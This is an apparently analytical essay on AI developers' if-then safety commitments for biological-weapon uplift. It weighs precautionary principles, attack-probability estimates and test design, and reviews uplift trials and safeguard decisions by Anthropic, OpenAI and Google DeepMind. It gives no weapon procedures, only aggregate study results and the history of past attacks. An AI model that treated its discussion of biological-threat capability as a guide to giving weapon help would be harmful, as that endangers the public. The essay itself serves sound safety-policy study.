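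An if-then commitment has much the same damage condition but a stronger knowledge condition, because the developer needs evidence that the model would substantially help someone make a weapon. This largely avoids Manson's objection, since a critic who claims that the safeguards could cause a catastrophe would need comparable evidence.

The evidence an if-then commitment requires covers only part of the causal connection between a model and an attack. Uplift studies can show how much the model would help an attacker, but the commitment assumes only that someone might attempt an attack, without evidence that anyone will.

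This makes the commitment similar to David Resnik's rule, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, that we should take reasonable measures against threats that are plausible and serious. Resnik requires scientific arguments that a threat is plausible, but a threat can meet that standard even if we think it will almost certainly never happen. A well-run uplift study provides a good scientific argument that a model could contribute to an attack, but it doesn't show that an attack is at all likely.

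Stephen Gardiner's version of the principle would be a poorer fit. He recommends maximin, which means choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome, but only under certain conditions. One is that the decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees. That is hard to claim about AI, since people hope for large benefits in medicine and elsewhere. A company can make an if-then commitment without claiming this, because the commitment doesn't affect weaker models and delays a capable one only until the safeguards are ready.

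Knowing how the harm would come about also makes it easier to choose a remedy. Turner and Hartzell point out that the less we know about a harm's causes, the harder it is to tell which precautions would work. GAO had this difficulty with the medical stockpile. A developer worried about a model's advice at least knows to keep the advice from attackers and the weights from thieves.

Turner and Hartzell have two further complaints about precautionary principles. One influential version, the Wingspread statement of 1998, doesn't specify who must take the precautions. The versions they examine also set no upper limit on precaution unless they bring back the weighing of costs that the principle was supposed to avoid. If-then commitments do better on both counts, since they place the duty on the developer and specify the safeguards. But a developer might still spend a great deal before it could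 show that a determined user would reliably fail to get the dangerous help, as Karnofsky's standard requires.

The older remedies, such as trained doctors and stocks of medicine, are useful after an attack no matter how the attackers got their knowledge, and some would also help in a natural epidemic. Restrictions on an AI model can prevent only attacks that depend on that model. So there is a reasonable case for broad preparations even without the catastrophe principle, and a commitment to restrict models doesn't replace them.

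### When the difference shrinks

An if-then commitment's advantage over the 1990s argument depends on how precise the threshold is, whether a model can fail the tests, and whether the requirement can ever end.

If a precautionary rule requires more than bare possibility, someone has to decide how much evidence is enough. Turner and Hartzell call this the "threshold problem", and they doubt that anyone can make such a rule precise without making it less plausible. Karnofsky's 10 percent threshold is open to this objection, since it's hard to explain why a model that gives novices a 9 percent chance of success should face no restrictions.

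An arbitrary number isn't a serious problem for a rule that people have to act on. The health department planned local medical systems for 1,000 casualties and told GAO that the number was arbitrary but reasonable for planning. A city could still work out what it needed to treat 1,000 people.

A vague threshold is worse than an arbitrary one because the result depends on who reads the rule. If any assistance counts as "significant help", a model that can explain a biology textbook reaches the threshold, and the developer is again acting on a mere possibility. If only help that guarantees success counts, no model will ever reach the threshold. The commitment keeps its advantage for models that are above or below the threshold on any reasonable reading. For other models, the developer's attitude to risk may matter more than the test results.

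There is no test that could show the capability is absent. A high score on a set of biology questions doesn't establish that a model has the capability, and the score is weaker evidence the more harmless models would score just as high.

Suppose a developer starts with a 10 percent credence that its new model has the capability, and that every capable model would pass the test. If 20 percent of models without the capability would pass too, a pass raises the probability to

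0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20) ≈ 36 percent

If 95 percent of them would pass, the probability rises only to

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 10.5 percent

In both cases, a failure would reduce the probability to zero. But a model without the capability fails the easier test only one time in twenty.

A developer may apply the safeguards because it can't rule the capability out, without finding that it is present. The strength of that reason depends on the tests. A developer learns a good deal about its model from a hard test but almost nothing from an easy one, so after an easy test "we cannot rule it out" means little more than it did in the 1990s. The commitment still has a clearer remedy than the catastrophe principle, but its knowledge condition is then about as weak. To restore the difference, the developer would need a harder test that a model without the capability would often fail, such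 as a laboratory study with novices.

Once a model has dangerous knowledge, it will normally keep it. Newer models are usually more capable, so a developer whose model has crossed the threshold can expect its successors to cross it too. From then on, the condition makes little practical difference to that developer, which no longer benefits from waiting to apply safeguards.

Evidence can still justify permanent safeguards if good tests showed the capability. But stricter controls on materials might later stop novices at another step, or a better study might show that the model had never given them much help. If neither development could end the requirement, the developer would be maintaining the safeguards regardless of new evidence. GAO recommended reassessing threats and risks periodically because threats change and countermeasures become outdated. A developer could do the same, and could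 state in advance what evidence would allow it to relax the safeguards.

The worst case is when a developer activates a requirement as a precaution after an uninformative test, and the requirement has no way to lapse. The developer is then acting on the possibility of a catastrophe, and because that possibility never goes away, the requirement stays in place. This is the same reasoning as the catastrophe principle, applied to a narrower remedy.

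The table shows which features of the 1990s argument carry over to an if-then commitment.

| Feature of the 1990s argument | Does it carry over? | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| No estimate of how many people will attempt an attack | Yes | When the threshold describes an ability; a threshold based on expected harm, like Google DeepMind's, needs at least a rough estimate |
| Immense harm as a main reason to act | Yes | In all cases |
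| Bare possibility is enough | In part | Always for attackers' intentions; for the model's ability, only if the threshold is very broad or the tests are uninformative |
| Costs begin immediately | In part | Testing and preparation cost money from the start; restrictions on the model wait for the trigger |
| No limit on the remedy | Mostly not | Provided that the developer specifies the safeguards and what counts as sufficient |
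| No evidence could show that action is unnecessary | No | Provided that a model can fail the tests and the requirement can lapse |

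## Reasons for leaving attack probability out

A developer could include the chance of an attack in its trigger. For example, it might require safeguards only once a model would substantially help a novice make a biological weapon and at least one group a year is trying to make one. Anthropic and OpenAI have no such second condition, and Google DeepMind's closest equivalent is a reference to expected harm.

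There are four main arguments for leaving out the probability of an attack: nobody can estimate it well, people with opposed forecasts can agree more easily without it, evidence of attempts would come too late, and a developer that profits from release would be tempted to estimate it too low. Each argument could support the modest conclusion that the probability doesn't belong in the commitment's trigger, or the much stronger one that we don't need it at all, even to decide whether the commitment is worth having or how much to spend on safeguards.

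### Nobody can estimate it well

A trigger is useful only if someone can tell when a model has met it. To tell whether attempted attacks have passed a certain rate, a developer would need good evidence from past attacks or intelligence reports, or about the likely choices of future attackers.

There have been few past biological attacks. *Going Viral*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, reports that biological weapons were involved in 38 of the more than 200,000 terrorist events listed in the Global Terrorism Database between 1970 and 2019. A more specialised database had 107 bioterrorist incidents as of 2017. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons by Violent Non-State Actors* counts 123 events with biological agents from 1990 to 2020. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie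 (2017) found estimates from 0.35 to 3.5 incidents a year. These figures depend heavily on what counts as an incident, since many of the recorded ones were hoaxes, threats or attacks that hurt nobody.

The best-known cases also have little in common. In 1984 the Rajneeshees, a religious cult in Oregon, contaminated food in restaurants and grocery stores, and *Going Viral* says they wanted to keep people from voting in a local election. Aum Shinrikyo sought biological weapons to cause human extinction, according to Millett and Snyder-Beattie, but it used nerve gas in its Tokyo attack. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, and the sender's aims apparently included spreading fear and disruption. Only Aum clearly wanted a catastrophe of the kind Karnofsky's threshold describes, so a count of all three is a poor guide to how often someone tries to cause one.

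*Going Viral* found no evidence that anyone has carried out a successful mass-casualty terrorist attack with a contagious agent. This is only somewhat reassuring, because if the chance of such an attack were 6 percent a year, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none in fifty years. The record is even weaker evidence about failed attempts, since some of them probably never came to light.

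Small attacks may also be a poor guide to large ones. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite earlier research on chemical and biological terrorism in which attacks that kill ten times as many people are only about three times rarer. If that pattern continued indefinitely, attacks in each tenfold size range would account for about three times as many expected deaths as those in the range below, and most of the expected harm would come from attacks larger than any on record. As they say, this is a naive extrapolation, but it shows why one small incident a year is compatible with very different levels of risk.

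Predicting attackers' choices is hard for a different reason, which is that attackers can respond to the prediction. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, criticise analysts for estimating terrorism risk much as they estimate earthquake risk, by multiplying the probability of an attack by its chance of success and its consequences. They imagine experts who rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, because the defenders may be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they would probably fail. He chooses the third, so the two attacks the experts ranked most likely do not happen.

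Keeping the estimate secret doesn't fully solve the problem. In another of their examples, attack A has a 30 percent chance of success and attack B has 60 percent, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. Concentrating the defence budget on one attack would reduce its deaths to 100,000, while splitting the budget would reduce the deaths from either to 200,000. B looks like the attacker's better option, so the defender concentrates on B. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work, and switches to A if it wouldn't. Concentrating on B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the budget saves 576,000. The defender's estimates were accurate, but he chose the worse defence because the attacker could learn whether B would work and he didn't know. A capable AI adviser might give attackers this kind of information.

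Similarly, if a developer announced that it had left a model unguarded because nobody was likely to misuse it, it would be telling would-be attackers which model to use.

Intelligence agencies may know more than AI companies about who is trying to carry out a biological attack, but much of what they know is secret, so a company usually can't see it and outsiders couldn't check a trigger that relied on it. Governments have also struggled to turn what they know into probabilities. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) found that the department's 2006 assessment contained mathematical and statistical mistakes, and that some of its models were far more detailed than the data could support.

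The best objection is that a number can matter even if we don't know it. When a developer decides that a safeguard is worth its cost, it implies something about how many attempts to expect. In the earlier example, the model raises an attempt's chance of success from 2 to 12 percent, each success does $100 billion of damage, and safeguards cost $5 billion a year. If the safeguards work perfectly, they are worth the cost only if N, the number of attempts a year, is at least

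$5 billion / (0.10 × $100 billion) = 0.5

So a developer that argues these safeguards are worth their cost is assuming, explicitly or not, that there will be at least one attempt every two years.

Uncertainty about the probability of an attack doesn't justify less caution either. Millett and Snyder-Beattie point out that when we think a catastrophe is very unlikely, being less sure of the estimate typically means the risk is greater. Suppose we are 90 percent confident that there is one attempt a century, but think there is a 10 percent chance that there is one a year. The expected rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.11 attempts a year, about eleven times our best guess.

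Someone who wants to leave N out of the trigger can accept all of this. A rough range for N may be enough to decide whether safeguards are worth having, but applying a trigger that includes N requires knowing whether N is above or below a particular threshold. Brown and Cox suggest considering every probability consistent with what the defender knows, and choosing the action with the smallest maximum expected loss. If N could be anywhere from one attempt a century to one a year, the maximum expected loss from releasing the model without safeguards would be $10 billion a year, so the developer should pay the $5 billion for safeguards. If the top of the range were one attempt a decade, the maximum would be $1 billion a year, and the same method would advise against the safeguards.

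Brown and Cox add that information is worthless if it can't change the decision. If each successful attack did $1 trillion of damage, the safeguards would be worth their cost even if there were only one attempt every twenty years. Someone who was sure that attempts were more frequent than that wouldn't need a better estimate. This is a good reason to leave N out of the trigger, but it relies on a judgment about N.

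### Opposed forecasters can agree on a conditional

In his paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky says that people can adopt if-then commitments without agreeing on whether major AI risks are imminent. Those who expect dangerous models soon can expect important safeguards soon, while those who expect such models much later, or never, can expect the commitments to involve little more than running evaluations.

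If testing a model costs $5 million and adding safeguards costs $100 million, as in the earlier example, someone who sees a 1 percent chance of the model reaching the threshold expects the commitment to cost $6 million, which is cheap insurance. Someone who puts the chance at 60 percent expects it to cost $65 million, but thinks the safeguards will probably be needed. If the trigger also included a forecast of attacks, they would have to agree on that forecast before they could sign.

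Karnofsky had already made this case in a 2023 post, which a commenter quotes in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He said he was excited about such policies partly because people who didn't share his estimates of the risks should support them too.

The two people in the example disagree about when a capable model will arrive, and people also disagree about attackers. *Going Viral* predicts that bioterrorism will remain rare. It argues that contagious weapons appeal mainly to groups with apocalyptic or similarly extreme aims, because a group with narrower goals would risk killing its own supporters. But it allows that new technology might increase the threat.

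If someone with this view expects one attempt a century, the safeguards in the earlier example would prevent only $100 million of expected damage a year, at a cost of $5 billion. They might have signed the commitment because they thought no model would reach the threshold for decades. Once a model did, they would have good reason to want out, and the agreement would break down just when it was supposed to take effect.

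One reply is that the commitment still narrows the disagreement, because the parties have agreed on which capability matters and how to test for it. They may also be able to agree on cheaper safeguards, since even someone who expects one attempt a century should accept effective safeguards that cost less than $100 million a year. But to find that compromise, they have to discuss how many attempts they expect. They can leave the number out of the text, but they should discuss it before signing, or they may find out too late that they never agreed on the safeguards.

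### Waiting for attempts would be too late

The premises of this argument are that good safeguards take a long time to build, that an attack may come with little warning, and that a single attack could do enormous damage. If all three are true, a developer can't wait for evidence that people are trying to misuse its model. It needs a trigger it can observe earlier, such as what the model can do.

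The first premise is well supported. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the work Anthropic had to do to make its models even moderately resistant to jailbreaks. Staff had to build classifiers into the company's products, keep them cheap and reliable, and update the products as the classifiers changed. They also had to handle complaints from customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who should get exemptions, and get partners that host the models to run the same protections. Many of them were busy with other priorities. Protecting the weights from state-backed thieves would be much harder. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, saw no plausible way to do it within about two years without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the company's work to a similar degree.

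Suppose safeguards take eighteen months to build and an attacker needs six months, like the novice Karnofsky describes. A developer that started work on the same day as the attacker would finish a year too late, and it would probably learn of the attempt only after that day.

An increase in attempts would also be hard to notice. If the rate doubled from one a decade to one every five years, the chance of seeing at least one attempt in the next five years would rise from 39 to 63 percent. A developer that saw one attempt in that time could hardly tell whether the rate had changed.

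Karnofsky points out that if AI made large-scale fraud easier, early incidents might lead banks to improve their detection before the losses became too great. Society might not get the same chance to learn from early biological attacks, because the first successful one of the kind he describes might already be a catastrophe.

But although a long lead time is a reason to prepare, it doesn't justify a particular threshold. The argument applies equally to 1 percent, 10 percent or 50 percent. By itself, it also doesn't justify turning the safeguards on once they are built. If a developer had working classifiers and could activate them within a day, it would no longer need eighteen months' notice. It could build them now and wait for evidence of attempts before imposing them on its customers.

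Another reason is that the first clear evidence of an attempt might be the attack itself. Safeguards activated after that also can't take back dangerous advice a model has already given or weights that have already been stolen. So when a model is capable enough and a successful attack would be bad enough, it is reasonable to activate the safeguards before anyone is known to be attempting one. The capability threshold still depends partly on how many attempts we expect and how burdensome the safeguards are.

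For some safeguards, the lead time doesn't matter. Karnofsky says that if quick, cheap measures would reduce a risk to a low level, a developer can take them as soon as the risk seems even somewhat plausible. The developer then has little need for an if-then commitment.

### A rule fixed in advance resists wishful thinking

A developer usually makes money by releasing a model, so it has an incentive to conclude that the release is safe. If the decision depends on N, the developer can reach that conclusion by choosing a low estimate. In the example where the safeguards were worth their cost at 0.5 attempts a year, an estimate of 0.4 would justify going without them, and nobody could show from the historical record that 0.4 was wrong. The developer needn't be dishonest to do this, since people easily believe an estimate that lets them do what they already want to do.

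An if-then rule reduces this temptation in two ways. The developer chooses the threshold before knowing which model will reach it or how much a delay will cost. The rule also depends on the model's capabilities, which the developer can study by testing the same model many times, varying the conditions and letting outside evaluators repeat the work. The developer can't study terrorists this way and may not even be able to identify them. In a reply on the same subject, Brown and Cox add that experts have a poor record of predicting what hostile groups and political leaders will do.

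One objection is that the developer still has to decide what counts as significant help, which novices to recruit for the tests, and how hard to try to draw out the model's best performance. A developer that wants a particular answer can get it through these choices instead of through an estimate of N. Reaching a threshold can also be so burdensome that the developer has an incentive not to declare that the model has reached it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, this was one of Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its policy.

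The developer may also be able to change the rule. In the LessWrong discussion, one critic argued that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can revise the commitment whenever it likes. On this view, whether Anthropic pauses depends on whether its leaders think pausing is a good idea at the time. Karnofsky accepts that vaguer policies leave more room for motivated reasoning. But he now thinks that binding commitments are harder to get right than he had expected, and that a bad one can stop a company from doing what would be safest.

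A capability trigger still leaves the developer some discretion, but its use is easier to check. If the developer publishes its method and scoring rules before the test, outsiders can see whether it followed them, and another evaluator can try to reproduce the result. There is no comparable way to check whether an estimate of attack probability, such as 0.4 attempts a year, was honest.

Having to explain a decision in public can also influence what a developer decides. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections, it wrote a report on why it believed they met the standard. Karnofsky says that when staff later considered changing the protections or granting exemptions, people often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. He thinks this discourages, but doesn't rule out, changes that increase risk. This is one insider's account, but the mechanism is plausible,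 provided the developer publishes enough for others to judge its decisions. Tests that a company runs in private and interprets alone are not much better than a private guess about what terrorists will do.

This argument is also specifically about developers. A government agency or research institute with no stake in the release wouldn't have the same reason to choose a low number. Its estimate might still be poor, but we couldn't reject it as a developer's wishful thinking about its own product.

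### From the trigger to the whole justification

The best reasons for leaving N out of the trigger are that it is hard to estimate and that the developer has a conflict of interest. A condition that is hard to observe and easy to skew makes a poor trigger, even if it matters a great deal. The lack of warning is also a good reason, as long as an attack could be catastrophic and the developer can test the model before release. The argument from agreement is weaker, because it works only if people who expect few attacks would still accept the safeguards when a model reaches the threshold.

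None of these reasons justifies leaving N out of the case for the commitment entirely. The argument that N is hard to estimate comes closest. We would have to justify safeguards without attack probabilities if they were meaningless, not just uncertain, but the evidence from past attacks and adaptive attackers doesn't show that they are. We can be fairly confident that there are fewer than a thousand serious attempts a year, and even an upper limit that high can rule out some policies.

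In some cases a rough estimate of N is enough. If the safeguards in the earlier example cost $50 million a year instead of $5 billion, they would be worth having even if there were only one serious attempt every two hundred years. Most people would accept without further research that attempts are at least that frequent, so a developer could justify the safeguards on that assumption alone. It would need to say more to justify safeguards that cost billions or delay important medical research.

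Without N, it is also hard to compare biological attacks with other dangers. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation made this criticism of an American bioterrorism assessment that concentrated on capabilities and paid little attention to what was known about adversaries. The Center thought the assessment might help officials decide how to respond to an attack, but not how worried to be about bioterrorism compared with other terrorism or natural disease. Similarly, we can't determine from a capability test whether society should spend its next billion dollars on restricting AI models or on preparing for pandemics. Karnofsky himself expects judgments about likelihood and risk tolerance to play a large part in which if-then commitments people make.

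## Safeguards activated because danger could not be ruled out

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each applied their safeguards against biological misuse to a model without finding that the model had the dangerous capability. Anthropic said it could no longer rule the capability out. OpenAI said it lacked definitive evidence but preferred to take precautions. It depends largely on the tests behind these decisions whether they were sound reasoning or a new version of the 1990s warnings.

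### Why passing a test proves so little

Anthropic distinguishes rule-out tests from rule-in tests. A rule-out test, such as a set of biology questions, is easier than the dangerous task, so a model that fails it probably can't do the task, but passing is only weak evidence that it can. A rule-in test is hard enough that a model that consistently passes has probably crossed the threshold. Most of Anthropic's tests are rule-out tests, because a rule-in test usually requires a trial with human participants and is much harder to run.

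Rule-out tests were reassuring only while models failed them. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was outperforming 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, as Luca Righetti recounts in a post for METR (2026). Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, examined the three sets of biology questions that developers used most often. Models were already close to the maximum score on two of them, and the third was the virology test on which o3 had done so well. Such question sets made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's biological evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's.

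Karnofsky proposed the limit eval, the hardest practical test, and advised assuming a strong possibility that any model that passes it has the dangerous capability. He had in mind a test feasible within about a year, and he also wanted it to improve the cheap tests. The designer of a cheap test would have to argue that a model couldn't pass the limit eval without first passing the cheap test, so that failing the cheap test would be strong evidence of safety.

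Anthropic acted before anyone had run a test that hard on its model, which had passed many of the cheap ones.

### Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it used its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. Anthropic said that it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. Its policy called for the safeguards unless the company had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the capability threshold, which puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that the model is safe.

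In the most informative test, Anthropic hired groups of eight to ten people through two outside firms and gave them up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

The control group scored 25 percent on average and the group with Opus 4 scored 63 percent, or 2.53 times as much. According to Anthropic's threat analysis, a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable, and a ratio of 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was therefore within the acceptable range. Every participant also made critical failures. Anthropic nevertheless considered the result close enough to the threshold that it couldn't rule the capability out.

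With groups this small, that was a reasonable reading. Each average had a margin of 13 points in either direction, so the ratio could be as low as 1.3 (50 divided by 38) or as high as 6.3 (76 divided by 12). The result was therefore compatible with both acceptable and significant additional risk. Even a small change in the control group's average, from 25 percent to 22, would have mattered, because it would have raised the ratio to about 2.9.

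Ho and Berg point out that the upper threshold, five times the control group's 25 percent, is 125 percent, which no one could score if the maximum is 100. Anthropic's alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, would require 105 percent if it means the difference between the two scores. Unless the scale went above 100, no model could have reached either threshold, and the trial could not have shown that the capability was present.

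Anthropic also acknowledged that a written plan is a weak substitute for a real attempt, which requires materials, persistence and laboratory skill. It said it had used a similar threshold anyway, to be conservative.

Besides the planning trial, the evidence included three days of questioning of the models by Deloitte's specialists. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in some parts of the process but also made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Anthropic also tested whether the models could complete two long virology tasks by themselves. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model that Anthropic released at the same time, is a useful comparison.

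| Test | Anthropic's lines | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, ratio to the control group | Acceptable up to 2.8; significant additional risk from 5 | 1.70 | 2.53 |
| First virology task, best of five attempts | Ruled out below 0.50; ruled in above 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Second virology task, success within five attempts | Ruled out below 0.50; ruled in above 0.80 | 0.635 | 0.72 |
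| Virology questions with images | The expert average, 22.1 percent | Above | Above |
| Safeguards after the tests | | ASL-2 | ASL-3 |

Anthropic weighed the results together instead of applying these thresholds mechanically. It gave Opus 4 the stronger safeguards even though the model was within the acceptable range in the planning trial, and did not give them to Sonnet 4, which was in the uncertain range on both virology tasks. This approach gave Anthropic some room to reach the answer it preferred. But the harder tests did separate the two models, although the image questions did not, and Anthropic treated the models differently as a result. If the bare possibility of danger had been enough to require the safeguards, Anthropic would have had to restrict both models.

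Anthropic also had a reason largely unrelated to Opus 4's capabilities. It had expected since its previous release that some model would soon need the safeguards, and using them early let it develop and refine them before then. It said it might remove or adjust them if it concluded that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold, but did not specify what result would lead it to do so.

Ho and Berg concluded that Anthropic was largely justified. They thought the tests did not provide strong evidence that a model could enable an amateur to build a weapon, but this was largely because the tests revealed so little, and the results they did produce made the danger plausible. I find those results a more persuasive justification than the weakness of the tests. If poor tests were enough to justify restrictions, a developer that knew less about its model would have more reason to restrict it.

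### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer, as having High capability in biology and chemistry. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card*, the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, but chose a precautionary approach. Fortune (2025) reported that Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, was also not certain that it could, but thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive safeguards. The safeguards included training the model to refuse suspicious requests and passing potentially unsafe ones to experts for review.

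"No definitive evidence" is vague, because it would be true whether OpenAI thought the chance that the model had the capability was 5 percent or 90 percent. Outsiders also had less evidence than they did for Opus 4. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers that month and credited only Anthropic with a trial of this kind.

OpenAI soon treated other models the same way. It used almost identical words about the reasoning version of GPT-5, again citing a lack of definitive evidence. GPT-5.5 Instant was the first model in the Instant line that OpenAI classified as High.

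Google DeepMind's nearest equivalent came in August 2025. Its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model may have reached the "early warning alert threshold" for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to The Decoder. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, an alert means that a model may reach the critical level before the company next runs its tests. This was a weaker finding than Anthropic's and OpenAI's, because those companies were unsure about the models they already had.

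### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A much harder test began a month after the release of Opus 4. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Together the tasks were a safe model of the work involved in building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. They gave participants goals but no protocols, and the staff assessing the results did not know who had used a model.

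Four people with AI models (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, which was the main measure, compared with five people without them (6.6 percent). Models seemed to help more with individual steps. In the cell-growing task, those with models finished about six days sooner, and 68.8 percent of them succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the others. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked.

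Hong and colleagues pooled the results in an analysis they designed after seeing the data. They estimated that models make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that models make success less likely.

So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without models and 40.4 percent with them. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

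The result is more informative in percentage points, however. On a rough calculation, four successes against five are hard to reconcile with models adding more than about seven points to a novice's chance of completing the core tasks. The success rate with models could still be as high as 13 percent, so the trial doesn't quite rule out Karnofsky's 10 percent even for these tasks. But his threshold is for producing and releasing a weapon, which is much harder than completing three laboratory exercises with equipment and materials provided.

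The trial also bears directly on Anthropic's decision because the models available to participants included Opus 4, without safety classifiers. It suggests that Opus 4 probably did not bring typical novices close to Karnofsky's threshold. Anthropic couldn't have known this in May 2025, and the trial doesn't settle the matter. Real attackers might have longer than eight weeks and might use the models better than the participants who had them, forty percent of whom never uploaded a photograph of their work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

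A study of computer-based tasks had very different results. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult biology problems and up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. They also beat experts on three of the four problem sets with expert scores. The study had only 57 participants, in two groups of 10 and 47, and everyone knew whether they were using a model.

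Both studies used models from about the same period, yet the lowest plausible effect on the computer tasks is about as large as the highest plausible effect in the laboratory. The comparison is loose because one study measured accuracy and the other measured completed tasks, but it is good evidence that a novice who can get the right answer with a model's help may be unable to do the laboratory work. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with models from 2026.

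### The dispute over tacit knowledge

One explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people usually learn through practice and can't easily put into words. Sceptics often argue that a novice would fail without it, however good the written advice. They also argue that an attacker would need a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to obtain secretly. Ho and Berg think the evaluations of 2025 did not fully address either objection. But they suspect that sceptics overstate the importance of manual skill, and note that many people already have access to a laboratory.

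Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a RAND paper, that safety assessments which rely on tacit knowledge create a false sense of security. Their main historical example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make a bomb. They think the elements of success in such projects can mostly be put into words, and that a language model can therefore supply them. They also questioned three models from 2024 about a test case in virology and judged the guidance accurate. From this they conclude that models could already guide a motivated person to a biological weapon.

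That conclusion is stronger than Brent and McKelvey's evidence. One bomber's success shows that a determined amateur can sometimes manage difficult chemistry, but not how often amateurs succeed or whether the same is true of biology. Accurate guidance is only useful to someone who can follow it, and Brent and McKelvey did not test whether people could. Hong and colleagues did, with newer models, and found that few participants finished the tasks.

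But the laboratory trial doesn't fully support the sceptics either. More than half of the novices grew cells without any AI model, although this was supposed to be hard because it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Many more failed at assembling DNA, where the models often gave incorrect sequences and reagents. Those are errors of knowledge and reasoning, and newer models may make fewer of them. However, participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that some skills are easier to learn by watching.

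The dispute affects how strongly a high score on a written test indicates that a model has crossed the threshold. If manual skill is the main obstacle, a model could answer every question correctly and remain below the threshold, but if Brent and McKelvey are right, models that pass the written tests are probably already above it. Anthropic said in 2025 that it was unsure how important hands-on skill was compared with theoretical knowledge, and the experts it surveyed disagreed about how much of a barrier tacit knowledge is.

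### The "zone of ambiguity"

By February 2026 Anthropic had spent nine months in this position. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity" and admitted that it had expected its thresholds to be much clearer.

Slower tests had not resolved the problem. Anthropic had supported an extensive laboratory trial but said the results were ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the time such a study ended. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, for example, participants finished in August 2025 and the results appeared the following February, when Anthropic's most capable model was Opus 4.6 rather than Opus 4.

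The ambiguity also made it harder for Anthropic to persuade others. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to convince governments and other companies to act. A company can act on its own doubts, but they are a weak argument for asking a competitor to accept the same restrictions.

### Novel weapons

Anthropic has handled its threshold for novel weapons, CB-2, differently. In its *Risk Report* (February 2026), the company judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet give useful help to well-resourced groups trying to produce such weapons. It called the threat inherently uncertain and listed continued monitoring as its only current safeguard against it, although its existing classifiers for known weapons would presumably block some requests about novel ones too.

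It reached a similar conclusion about a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, under the revised threshold, which asks whether a model can substitute for scarce specialists. Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence agreed that the model was probably below the threshold, but had several complaints about how Anthropic had established this:

- The decision depended heavily on the opinions of a small number of experts, possibly fewer than ten, of whom only three assessed help with chemical weapons.
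- In one automated test, human participants may have had two to ten times the resources that the model had.
- Anthropic had let outsiders examine a near-final version of the model for other dangers, such as those from autonomous behaviour, but disclosed no such review for chemical and biological weapons.

The complaint about resources is the most serious for a rule-out test. A failure is reassuring only if a capable model would have passed. Suppose a reviewer starts out thinking there is an even chance that a model has the capability, and 80 percent of models without it would fail the test. If every capable model would pass, a failure reduces the probability to zero. But if one capable model in five would also fail, because the testers didn't draw out its best performance, the probability after a failure is

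(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 20 percent

There is also some evidence that models help experts. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview with biologists with PhDs, those using a model scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. Graders considered none of the plans fully viable.

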